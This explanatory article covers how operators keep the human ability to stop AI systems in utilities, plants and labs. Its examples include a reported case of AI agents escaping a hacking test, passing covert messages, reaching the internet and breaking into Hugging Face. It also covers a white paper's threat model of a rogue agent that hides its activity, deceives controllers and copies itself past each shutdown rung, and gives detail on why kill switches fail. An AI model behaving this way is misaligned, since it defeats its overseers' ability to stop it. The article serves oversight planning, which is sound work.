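# Keeping the Human Skill to Shut Down Deployed AI Systems

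## What it takes to stop an AI system that runs part of a service

Power companies, water utilities, hospitals and factories use AI software to run parts of their services. Some of these systems forecast demand or sort alarms, and some open and close valves. The organisation that uses such a system is the operator, and the company that runs or supplies the AI model is the provider. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in six other countries, describes several ways these systems can fail. A model loses accuracy when the plant changes and no longer resembles the data it learned from, an attacker can manipulate the model, and a language model can make up a plausible reading. The question for an operator is whether the people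 on duty could stop a failing system and keep the service running without it.

Much of the public debate in 2026 has been about "AI kill switches", which US politicians have proposed requiring. A kill switch is any prepared means of rapidly stopping an AI system or cutting it off, and in practice it is usually several controls held by different parties. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, points out that whoever has technical control of a switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Building a local switch is relatively easy. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, said the difficulty lies with the people, who have to decide when to pull the lever, perhaps before they have all the facts. They also have to deal with whatever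 the unplugged system was doing, which may be holding a column of boiling hydrocarbons at the right level.

### Six steps

A successful stop runs through six steps, and people have to get through all of them.

1. Notice. Someone sees, or an alarm shows, that the AI is misbehaving.
2. Decide. A person with the authority to do so orders the stop.
3. Cut off. Someone carries out a shutdown, which stops the AI system so that it no longer computes or acts, or an isolation, which cuts it off from the equipment, data and accounts it can act through, whether or not it is still running.
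4. Confirm. Someone checks that the AI really has stopped acting.
5. Run without. Staff keep the service going on its fallback, which may be work by hand, older software, another model or reduced capacity. If they cannot, they bring the equipment to a safe state, a condition in which they can leave it without causing harm.
6. Restart. Staff put the AI or a replacement back to work, and start up again anything that they had to halt.

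Each of these steps depends on the one before it. If a control room spots a fault in a minute but then waits two hours for a manager, the fault continues for those two hours. Cutting the AI off promptly causes an outage if the crew cannot run the equipment without it.

The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances of success at each of the six steps, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publishes planning figures for chemical plants. According to its *Control systems*, a person in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may fall to one in a hundred. If every step failed one time in ten, all six would succeed with a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. At one in a hundred, the result is 94 per cent. If five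 steps work 99 per cent of the time and the other works half the time, the result is 48 per cent, and no improvement to the five good steps can lift it above 50. HSE's figure covers a person's response as a whole, so applying it to each of the six steps probably overstates the risk of failure. The calculation still shows that an operator should spend money on the weakest step, which may not be the switch.

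### Stopping the model, isolating it, halting the process

People say "shutdown" for three acts that different parties carry out, with quite different results.

The provider can stop the model on its own servers, possibly just by cutting their power or network connection. This can disable the AI for every customer who depends on those servers. An operator that did not request the stop experiences it as a failure. CISA notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. It advises operators to ask vendors whether the product can work on site without one, and to settle in advance when AI features can be turned off, with the operator controlling this.

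The operator can isolate the AI so that its output no longer reaches a valve, a pump or a patient record, even if the model keeps running elsewhere. Operators can do this at several levels, from changing a software setting to unplugging a network cable, and it is the step they have the most control over.

Staff or automatic devices can also halt the physical process, turning off the heat and stopping the flow. This is the most drastic of these acts, and it is not always enough to make the process safe. According to HSE, some plant becomes safe once someone isolates it or cuts its power, but other plant needs continued action, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that slows the reaction. A hospital ward has no equivalent of cutting the power, because its patients still need care.

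Halting a process can itself be dangerous. The *Safety Digest* of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reports that process accidents happen five times more often during startup than during normal running. That ratio comes from 1992 loss data, but a 2010 study of refineries similarly found that half of the accidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Two of the board's cases, neither involving AI, closely match the later steps of the chain. At a Mississippi chemical plant in 2002, staff believed that a distillation column, shut down five weeks earlier, was isolated and on standby, but nobody had confirmed the isolation. Steam leaked through manual valves and heated 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical left inside, and the column exploded, injuring three workers. In West Virginia in 2008, a vessel exploded and killed two people while staff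 were restarting a pesticide unit after an upgrade of its control system. The board found that the plant had not adequately trained staff on the new system.

An operator that can isolate its AI and keep the process running avoids most of this. If staff can stop the AI only by halting the plant, they have good reason to hesitate. As Vermeer told Hall, the costs of a shutdown are already a reason not to use a kill switch.

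### Advice, settings and direct control

How hard it is to stop an AI system depends a lot on how deeply the operator has built it in. Chemical plants are a good example because they already run mostly on simple automation. Staff choose a target, such as a temperature, and an ordinary controller moves a valve until the measurement matches. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, sorts AI for plants by where it fits into this setup.

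At the shallowest depth, the AI proposes a target and a person decides whether to use it. Stopping it means switching off its advice or ignoring it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns clinicians of possible sepsis, in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. Nothing physical depended on the alerts, and clinicians were still at the bedside. But the safety of such a pause depends on how well clinicians can spot sepsis without alerts, and those who have relied on the software for years may be less able to do so than they think.

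One level deeper, the AI enters the targets itself while staff supervise, and the ordinary controllers still move the valves. After the AI is stopped, those controllers keep working towards the last target it gave them. If that target was the problem, the problem continues until somebody finds the bad target and replaces it.

At the deepest level of integration, the AI sets the valve openings directly. If it is shut down, older automation or a person must take over adjusting them within the time the process allows. CISA urges caution with such AI because problems can escalate before staff notice them. The agencies advise operators to limit this kind of control where no human is in the loop, and to build in failsafes that return the process to conventional automation or manual control.

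### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-documented case of direct control by AI is a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. JSR Corporation owned the plant when the work began in 2020, and the business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The column has to separate substances with similar boiling points while keeping its liquid level steady and getting as much of its heat as possible from waste heat. Rain and changes in air temperature disturb the process, and conventional automation could not correct for them. Control-room staff therefore adjusted two valves by judgement, about every 15 minutes according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa.

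Yokogawa and its customer gave the job to a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error to earn a high score. It trained on a simulator of the plant, and engineers checked it against past and live data. For six months staff read its suggestions and typed in the valve settings they accepted. Then it controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits. From 17 January to 21 February 2022 it ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover. The run ended because the plant was closing for its annual maintenance, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the system had removed the need for manual inputs and cut steam use by 40 per cent compared with manual control. By 2026 it had been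 in routine use for more than four years without problems from the model, according to the ENEOS manager who presented the case at Yokogawa's conference. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the supplier and its customer, and it describes a system that worked, so it offers little information about what happens when the system fails.

A plant of this type has a safety instrumented system, separate from its everyday controls, whose sensors, logic and valves serve only to bring the equipment to a safe state. The system does this, or "trips" the equipment, when a measurement passes a set point tied to the safe operating limits. Interlocks also block actions that could start an accident. HSE wants such protection to be sufficiently independent of the control system that a fault in one does not disable the other. At Yokkaichi, the companies kept the existing interlocks in force, ran the control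 system alongside emergency shutoff devices and fire protection, and planned responses to an AI malfunction. The ENEOS manager said the AI was "never the only safety barrier". If it drove the column towards a dangerous condition and nobody noticed, the protection could still trip the plant. This substantial safeguard does not depend on anyone completing the first four steps of the chain.

A trip also responds only to physical conditions, not to whether the AI is behaving sensibly. An AI could waste steam or let the product's purity slip without causing a trip, as long as every measurement stayed within the safety limits. A trip halts the process, so the column stops making butadiene, and restarting it is hazardous. People are still needed to keep the column in production without the AI.

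"We can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation," says one of the plant's staff in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The DCS, or distributed control system, is the computer network staff use to run the plant. It had never been able to automate these two valves, so normal operation means a person adjusts them by judgement. People did that for years, using more steam, but the fallback works only while somebody on shift can still do it. ENEOS Materials gave the retirement of experienced staff as one reason for welcoming the AI. Those who remain face skill decay, the loss of a trained ability after a period without use or practice, and CISA names the erosion of manual skills as a risk of relying on AI. Yokogawa does not say how often anyone at Yokkaichi now runs the column by hand.

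### Having the control, the authority and the practice

Yokogawa reports that during the 35-day run, the AI moved the valves in ways that control-room staff had not thought of. This made them nervous, and several phoned a colleague to ask whether it was all right to stop it. They knew where the control was, but they either lacked the authority to use it or were unsure that they had it. In an emergency, the call would have delayed the shutdown. Nobody took over during those five weeks, so nobody practised doing so. The team says that staff now feel comfortable leaving the column to the AI. Four good years justify much of that comfort, but in that time staff have not needed to operate the valves themselves.

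An inspector can find a control by looking for it and confirm who has authority to use it by reading the written procedure, but can tell whether staff are practised only by watching them perform. Organisations rehearse in a tabletop exercise, where people talk through an emergency without touching the real system, or in a live drill, where they carry out the procedure on real equipment or a faithful simulator. Power companies have long faced a similar problem with black start, which means restarting a grid from total blackout without outside power. Engineers may never have to do this in a real emergency, but they must still be able to.

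Shutdown readiness is the demonstrated ability of the people on duty to stop or isolate an AI system, and keep the service safe, within a set time. At Yokkaichi, the AI keeps the column's level within 5 per cent of its target. A live drill would test readiness there by switching off the AI during an ordinary night shift and recording how closely the crew could hold that level by hand, and for how long.

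## Who notices the fault and who may order the stop

A stop begins with an alarm or with somebody's suspicion. Staff check whether the fault is real and find a person who may order a stop, and that person decides. All of this takes time before anyone touches a control:

time to an order = time to notice + time to check + time to reach someone with authority + time that person takes to decide

The operator has to add the time the cut-off takes to this total, then compare the result with how long the fault would take to do serious harm. Such harm may take minutes in a chemical plant or weeks in a billing department.

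Noticing a fault is slow when a wrong output looks like a right one, as when a forecast of electricity demand is 8 per cent too low. Checking is slow when only a specialist can interpret what the AI is doing and the specialist is at home. The staff at Yokkaichi spent time seeking authority when they phoned a colleague before touching the controls. The last delay comes from deciding whether to stop, because the harm from stopping is immediate and certain, while the harm from continuing is still a guess.

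People may fail to order a stop because they do not know the system is failing, lack the authority to stop it, or fear the consequences of a false alarm. Each obstacle needs its own remedy. A clearer display helps someone who has not seen the fault, but not a night supervisor who has seen it and must call a manager before stopping the system. Giving that supervisor written authority solves the problem only if they do not expect to be blamed for an unnecessary outage.

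### What 3,400 professionals said about halting AI

ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit, govern and secure computer systems, asked more than 3,400 people around the world how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident. Of these, 56 per cent did not know, 32 per cent believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7 per cent said it would take longer. Among the 681 European respondents, whom ISACA polled between 6 and 22 February, 59 per cent did not know and 21 per cent said they could do it within half an hour (ISACA, *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system*, 2026).

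In the full results, published in May, ISACA (2026) reported that only 12 per cent of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. A further 39 per cent did not know whether a documented process existed, according to *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026) in the trade publication IDM.

These answers are perceptions, mostly those of auditors, security staff and privacy officers. An auditor may not know how to stop the AI on a production line even if the shift supervisor could do it in a minute. The percentages count respondents, several of whom may work for the same employer, and "an AI system" could mean a chatbot or a program that moves valves. A person who does not know how long a stop would take may work somewhere that stops its AI quickly, so the answers do not support ISACA's suggestion that at most organisations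 a faulty AI system could run unchecked for more than half an hour.

There is as much reason to doubt the confident answers. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 per cent of respondents said they could halt an AI system within an hour but did not report a regularly tested process. That is more than half of those who gave the one-hour answer. Some may be right, but they are estimating a time their organisation does not regularly measure.

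When ISACA's poll asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28 per cent of respondents named the board or executives and 20 per cent did not know. That responsibility is separate from the authority to stop a system during a fault. A board can answer for a failure the following week, but somebody on shift can order a stop at three in the morning only if the board has already delegated that decision to them.

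### Knight Capital: looking for the cause while the losses grew

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The software was ordinary automation without AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the events of that morning. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

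Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders and send them to the stock markets. Before the trading day, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the program's eight servers. An old function on that server was still active, and it no longer registered when an order was complete. It therefore kept sending orders to the markets, millions in total, while processing 212 customer orders, and this produced 4 million trades. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

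Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that identified the error. Nobody had designed these e-mails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. At the opening, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their screen did not show limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

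They could have disconnected SMARS without knowing the cause. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally, and none to guide staff through a serious incident. Its technology team tried to find and repair the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused more orders to set off the old function.

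Most of the delay at Knight occurred because staff did not know about the warnings and then did not know the cause. Better alarms would have helped with the first problem. An easier remedy for the second is to let staff stop a system when it behaves abnormally and diagnose it afterwards. An operator can base such a rule for an AI system on signs staff can see, such as a target outside its usual range or more than a set number of actions in a minute. The rule matters more for AI than for Knight's router because engineers may need days to explain why a model produced a particular output, and sometimes they never can.

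### Piper Alpha: the price of stopping for someone else's emergency

Knight would have lost some of a morning's business by disconnecting its router. In the North Sea in 1988, shutting down was expensive, and the people who had to do it were on other platforms.

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform about 175 kilometres from Aberdeen. It gathered gas from two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, and sent it ashore with its own. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, Piper had a pair of pumps, one of which was always in service, and all three platforms would have had to shut down without them. At about 21:45 on 6 July, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, one of these pumps tripped, and gas alarms sounded shortly afterwards. An explosion hit the platform at about 22:00, and a high-pressure gas line from Tartan ruptured at about 22:20. The disaster killed 167 men.

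The Tartan and Claymore platforms did not shut off their lines to Piper after the first explosion, partly because of the cost, according to BookMyCourse's *Piper Alpha oil installation fire and explosion*. A training company's retelling is weak evidence of the managers' motives, but this one is believable because a manager who stopped would have given up his own platform's production for a fire elsewhere, whose extent he could not judge. Tartan and Piper also had different operators, Texaco and Occidental.

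An earlier stop might not have saved the platform. *Process Safety*, a retrospective from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the large quantity already inside the three high-pressure pipelines. Stopping production would have kept neighbouring platforms from adding more, but the pipes would still have been full. Only about 20 minutes passed between the first explosion and the rupture of the Tartan line, which left managers little time to consult anyone.

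Operators whose AI systems exchange data or instructions face a similar problem. The organisation that sees the damage may not control its source, while the one that does may see nothing wrong. For example, if a water utility's AI schedules pumping using a power company's price forecasts, the utility cannot stop the forecasts and the power company cannot see the reservoir. The operators can agree beforehand that each must disconnect after a specified event, such as a call from the other's control room. A manager then does not have to assess an emergency at another organisation before giving up production.

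### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

At Knight and on the neighbouring platforms, the system kept running while people were uncertain. In August 2026 OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, adopted the opposite default for some of its research, which now stops when people are uncertain. It did so after AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with software tools, escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

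The warnings had begun weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were passing messages through a server meant for software packages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the server down, and the next day investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the test only after another alarm on 19 July, 22 days after the June alarm.

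Those staff had noticed the activity and traced it correctly, but judged that it could continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Behaviour that looks like hacking may simply have seemed normal in a test of hacking. Responders also knew of the message board on 27 June, yet in early July its existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Staff may also have had too much to watch. In a letter to OpenAI, state attorneys general (2026) quoted a report in which four people familiar with the company's practices said employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from its tests.

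OpenAI first set out the new rule on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors examine what a model does and, where available, its written reasoning. If they identify a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for the company's more capable models. It takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

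Staff have the half-hour to check an alarm. The monitoring system has a separate 30-minute target for raising one after concerning activity surfaces, so almost an hour could pass before staff have to begin a pause, even if both targets are met. Alex Goryachev, a consultant on AI governance, points out in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (2026) that OpenAI has not said how long it takes to stop an agent after the first alarm. Stopping the agents within an hour would have helped at Hugging Face, where they took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. At Knight, a stop after an hour would have come too late to prevent any of the losses.

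### How a default moves the burden of proof

Under most procedures, a system keeps running until somebody makes the case for stopping it, but OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants it to run.

A short calculation gives the conditions in which this is sensible. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm if staff let a real fault continue, and *F* the cost of pausing for nothing. If a pause would prevent the harm, pausing has the lower expected cost when

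*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

If a needless pause costs £10,000 and a real fault would cost £1 million, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 1 per cent. An engineer who waits until a fault is more likely than not is using a threshold about fifty times too high. OpenAI's default sets the threshold close to zero for its most severe alarms, which is reasonable if the possible harm is very large compared with that of interrupting an experiment.

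Under this default, an employee on duty who pauses the work is doing what the company expects and need not prove afterwards that the danger was real, whereas letting the work continue requires evidence. This reduces the fear of raising a false alarm. It also partly settles who has the authority to stop the work, because the people who are paged can end the experiment. OpenAI says it will also specify who may pause or terminate activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

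Whether staff must pause a test now depends largely on how the company grades alarms. If the 30-minute rule had applied on 27 June, staff could not have dismissed the alarm as false, because they had confirmed the activity. They would have had to pause the test, but only if the alarm had the highest grade. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this assessment itself, after it knew what had happened.

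This rule governs only OpenAI's own research, but a utility or hospital could adopt a similar one. Whether it should depends heavily on *F*. OpenAI loses time and computing power when it pauses an experiment. If a factory can stop its AI only by halting production, at a cost of £500,000, the threshold in the example rises from 1 per cent to 33 per cent. A working fallback lowers the threshold again, so money spent on practising manual control also makes it easier to order a stop early.

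### Automatic trips and human judgement

The rule still depends on people answering their pagers. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if those people do not respond within a short time. In its account of 26 August, OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

The argument for automatic trips is strongest when harm arrives faster than people can notice a fault and order a stop. An automatic trip acts within its designed time at any hour, and nobody has to risk their reputation to trigger it. At Knight, some of one trading group's strategies already shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. But the account that accumulated the unwanted positions on 1 August had a $2 million limit with no automatic control. If Knight had connected that limit to SMARS, the program would probably have stopped early in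 the 45-minute incident, because the positions were worth billions of dollars by the end.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University recommends automatic circuit-breakers, similar to trading halts on stock exchanges, for accidental failures, including those where several AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise. For an AI system deliberately working against its controllers, he proposes a planned series of escalating measures that people authorise and verify, because the system could adapt to each response. His framework concerns catastrophic incidents and he has not tested it on real ones, but the need for automatic stops when failures happen too fast for human supervision applies equally to a pump or a trading program.

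False trips are the main drawback of automatic trips. A monitor that checked an AI system every hour and wrongly found a fault in one check out of a thousand would produce about nine false trips in its 8,760 checks a year. If the AI fails once a year and the monitor catches it, about nine trips in ten are false. Whether staff can tolerate this depends on what the trip does. If it isolates the AI and ordinary controllers take over, nine false trips are a nuisance. If it halts a chemical plant, they mean nine extra startups, and the CSB found that accidents are most frequent during startup. It therefore makes sense to readily automate isolation of the AI, but to automate halts of the process only for direct physical danger.

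Staff may also switch off protection that trips falsely too often. A sensible precaution can also leave automatic protection disabled when people need it. Piper Alpha kept its diesel fire pumps on manual during diving operations, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that this hindered the firefighting system, according to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990). The practice was unique to that platform and had continued despite a recommendation to change it. Automatic pumps would not have fully solved the problem, because scale had blocked many of the nozzles they supplied.

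A trip also cannot respond to a fault that its designers did not think to measure. Knight had a control that kept the price of each order within 9.5 per cent of the market price. It could not stop millions of unwanted orders at ordinary prices, and it did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the trouble. People can recognise that something is wrong without having defined it beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes failures that the company's tests had missed. The company observed them during limited internal use of a model and then paused access.

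Most operators would do better to let either an automatic monitor or a person on duty isolate the AI without the other's agreement. If each misses one fault in ten and their failures are independent, both miss only one in a hundred. The gain shrinks if they rely on the same faulty sensor, and false stops become more common because either can cause one. Restarting should need more agreement than stopping. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that its server had been compromised, and agents regained access to the internet the next day.

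Somebody also has to deal with what the system has already done. When Knight's orders stopped, the firm held unwanted net long positions of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net short positions of $3.15 billion in others. Its losses came from those positions. An automatic trip could have kept the positions much smaller, but traders would still have had to work out what the firm held and how to close it out.

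## Cutting the system off and checking that it has stopped

Whoever carries out an order to stop an AI system first has to decide where to cut it off. An AI agent that schedules a utility's pumps, for example, signs in with an account, acts through software, relies on a model in a data centre and communicates over a network. Staff could stop it by cutting off any one of these, but the side effects range from almost none to blank screens in the control room.

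Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from hardware up to software, and call whoever has technical control at a level the "intervention owner". Each level allows both precise and blunt actions. On a network, for example, someone can block one internet address or break the connections between many addresses. An organisation that uses AI in its service can cut the system off at six main points, listed here roughly from the most precise to the bluntest.

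| Where to cut | Who holds the control | What else stops | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and accounts | The operator's IT or control-system staff | Little, unless other programs share the account | Every account and password the AI uses |
| The software that lets the AI act | The operator or its software vendor | Other tasks that run through the same software | Which setting separates advice from action, and what is already in the queue |
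| The model service | The provider | The service of every customer using that model | The provider's emergency contact, and which products depend on the model |
| The network | The operator on its own site, telecoms companies beyond it | Everything else on the link, perhaps including remote control by staff | Which cables and wireless links lead to the equipment |
| The machines | Whoever runs the servers | Other programs on the same servers | Where the AI is running, and whether a copy will start elsewhere |
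| The electricity | Site staff for the building, the power company for the grid supply | Everything on the circuit, including cooling | Where the batteries and generators are, and how to stop them |

Disabling an account is usually the least disruptive way to cut off a system, but it may leave some access in place. A program that has already signed in may stay signed in, and an access token, a digital pass that a program presents instead of a password, may work until it expires. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product from MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the product probably can't block credentials that nobody has registered with it.

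One level down, the software around the model turns the model's text into actions, such as a command to a pump. If staff switch off that function, they can still read the AI's forecasts, but nothing it produces reaches the equipment. They also have to clear any commands that are waiting to run.

The withdrawal of two of Anthropic's Claude models in June 2026 stopped them at the level of the model service. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Hall describes, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the means of stopping a model this way. Stopping a model does not always stop the agent using it, because some software switches to a second model when the first is unavailable. The agent may then carry on with the same passwords.

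Staff can disconnect a network without understanding the AI, so this is a good choice when they are short of time or do not know what is wrong. The machines are easy to stop if the operator owns them and knows which ones they are. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could depend on a "keep-alive" signal, a message that must arrive every minute or the chip stops working. Nobody would have to find the machine to stop it. But any fault in the signal would also stop the chip, so an operator with no fallback would risk losing the AI without warning.

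Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive action that will halt the incident. That is sensible when there is time for a second attempt. If serious harm is five minutes away, the crew should cut the network and deal with the side effects, because a crew that takes four minutes to find the right account has no time left to learn that there was another one.

### A ladder with six rungs

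*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), examines a harder case, in which an AI system has escaped the control of the organisation using it and the US authorities want to stop it. The paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder and explains why each might fail.

1. The developer or the organisation using the AI detects the problem. This fails if the system conceals what it is doing or nobody is watching carefully enough.
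2. The developer or a cloud company voluntarily disconnects the system and revokes its credentials. The system may hold credentials that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on machines the developer does not control.
4. The data-centre company shuts down the facility. It may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order to compel it takes time.
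5. The authorities compel telecoms companies and internet exchanges to disconnect the facility. They would have to reach many private firms, a single missed path could defeat the effort, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit.
6. The power company or the government disconnects the facility from the grid. Backup power may keep it running, or the system may use computers outside the United States.

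The six rungs of the ladder for stopping a system could all fail together because, as Colgan and colleagues explain, their failures can share a cause. If each rung failed half the time and the failures were independent, all six would fail together in fewer than two cases in a hundred. But the upper rungs could all fail because the developer will not or cannot act, because the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or because people cannot agree quickly enough that control is lost. A capable system working against its controllers could try to cause all of these at once, for instance by deceiving the people who would order the stop. If one incident in ten involved a system able to defeat every rung, all six would fail in at least 10 per cent of incidents, however reliable each rung was against ordinary faults.

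The paper illustrates this with an invented firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a data centre that rents space to many companies. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. The developer has no control over the adapted version, and nobody has a complete list of the agent's access. The researchers think cutting the power would be most useful in cases like this, where the system is only moderately dangerous and is running somewhere identifiable. They set aside agents that can move to other computers before anyone can detect them and order a shutdown, because cutting the power probably wouldn't stop them.

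Even in this favourable case, Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. A court could eventually order the disconnection, but the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by then. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if private firms do not act voluntarily, and the grid a weak backstop. They also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

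Most of these legal difficulties don't apply to a utility that wants to cut off its own AI. It needs no court order to disable an account or unplug a cable in its own building. But it depends on other people when the AI runs on the provider's servers, when a contractor manages the network, or when somebody else's system is causing the damage. Those people have to answer the phone at night and believe the caller, and the utility can arrange both in advance.

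### Data centres that lost the grid and kept running

Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia has had three such events since 2024.

The first was on 10 July 2024, when a protective device on a high-voltage line failed at about 7 p.m. and automatic equipment tried repeatedly to put the line back into service. This caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. About 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid, all of it from data centres. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* puts the number of sites at 60. Their own controls had moved them to backup power, without the power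 company disconnecting any of them, and about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

A similar transfer of about 1,500 megawatts followed on 17 February 2025. The largest so far came on 22 July 2026. PJM, the regional grid operator, reported that a line failed at 7:56 a.m. and data centres using about 3,800 megawatts disconnected from the grid without warning. The first disconnections raised the voltage, which caused a second wave.

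These sites switched to backup power because their owners had built them to keep running when the grid voltage drops. Batteries take over at once and carry the computers until a diesel generator starts. Some sites switch to backup after a set number of dips, typically three in a minute, and stay on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. Opening the power company's switch to stop an AI will therefore start the generators. To turn the computers off, somebody inside the building has to shut down the backup supply as well, or wait for it to run out of fuel.

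Electrical cut-offs are still worth keeping. A hospital that runs a model on one server in its basement can switch off that server, battery included, and a hand-operated breaker works even if an attacker has stolen every password. For larger systems, *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that controls on energy matter most where dangerous AI depends on large, concentrated and visible sites. Training a new model often requires such sites. Running one takes far less computing power, as Colgan and colleagues point out, so the sites that can do it are smaller, more numerous and harder to see.

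### Knowing what the system is connected to

Feldgoise and colleagues write that before anyone can give a useful shutdown order, somebody has to work out where the incident is coming from, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that action, how to reach them and how to check that it worked. The crew may not have time to do this during an emergency, but an inventory lets staff settle most of it beforehand. For each connection between the AI and the service, the inventory records what the AI can reach, which account or token it uses, who can revoke that access, their out-of-hours phone number, what else will stop, and where to check that the cut has worked.

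The inventory has to be almost perfect to be useful, because a misbehaving system may need only one open route. If staff have a 95 per cent chance of recording any given connection, the chance that the inventory is complete is 81 per cent (0.95⁴) with four connections and 36 per cent with twenty.

Lists also go out of date. An engineer creates a second account to get round a fault, a contractor leaves a test link in place, or the emergency contact changes jobs. An agent with enough permissions can create credentials for itself. The skill therefore includes keeping the list accurate, and somebody must have time to do this regularly. One good check is to take the record of every command that reached the pumps last month and match each sender to an entry on the list. Any sender without a match is a person or program missing from the list. The check does not find routes that nobody used that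 month, which is a reason to inspect the cabinets as well.

The equipment also seems a better place to cut the AI system off, because an operator can usually count the wires into its own pumps but can never be sure it has found every route out of the system. If every remote command has to pass through one gateway next to the equipment, closing that gateway blocks every route, including any the operator has missed. Closing it also cuts off the staff's own remote control, so somebody may have to go to the site.

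### How Facebook lost the tools it needed

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. The outage was accidental and did not involve AI. Santosh Janardhan of the company's infrastructure team explained the cause the next day in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021). During routine maintenance, engineers ran a command to measure spare capacity on the network linking Facebook's data centres, and the command disconnected all of them. The company had a tool to block dangerous commands, but a bug let this one through.

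An automatic precaution then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, the computers that tell the rest of the internet where to find the company, were designed to treat lost contact with the data centres as a sign of a faulty connection and withdraw their own addresses. The servers were still working, but nobody could reach them. A keep-alive signal for AI chips would also treat lost contact as a reason to shut down, so a network fault could stop chips that were working properly.

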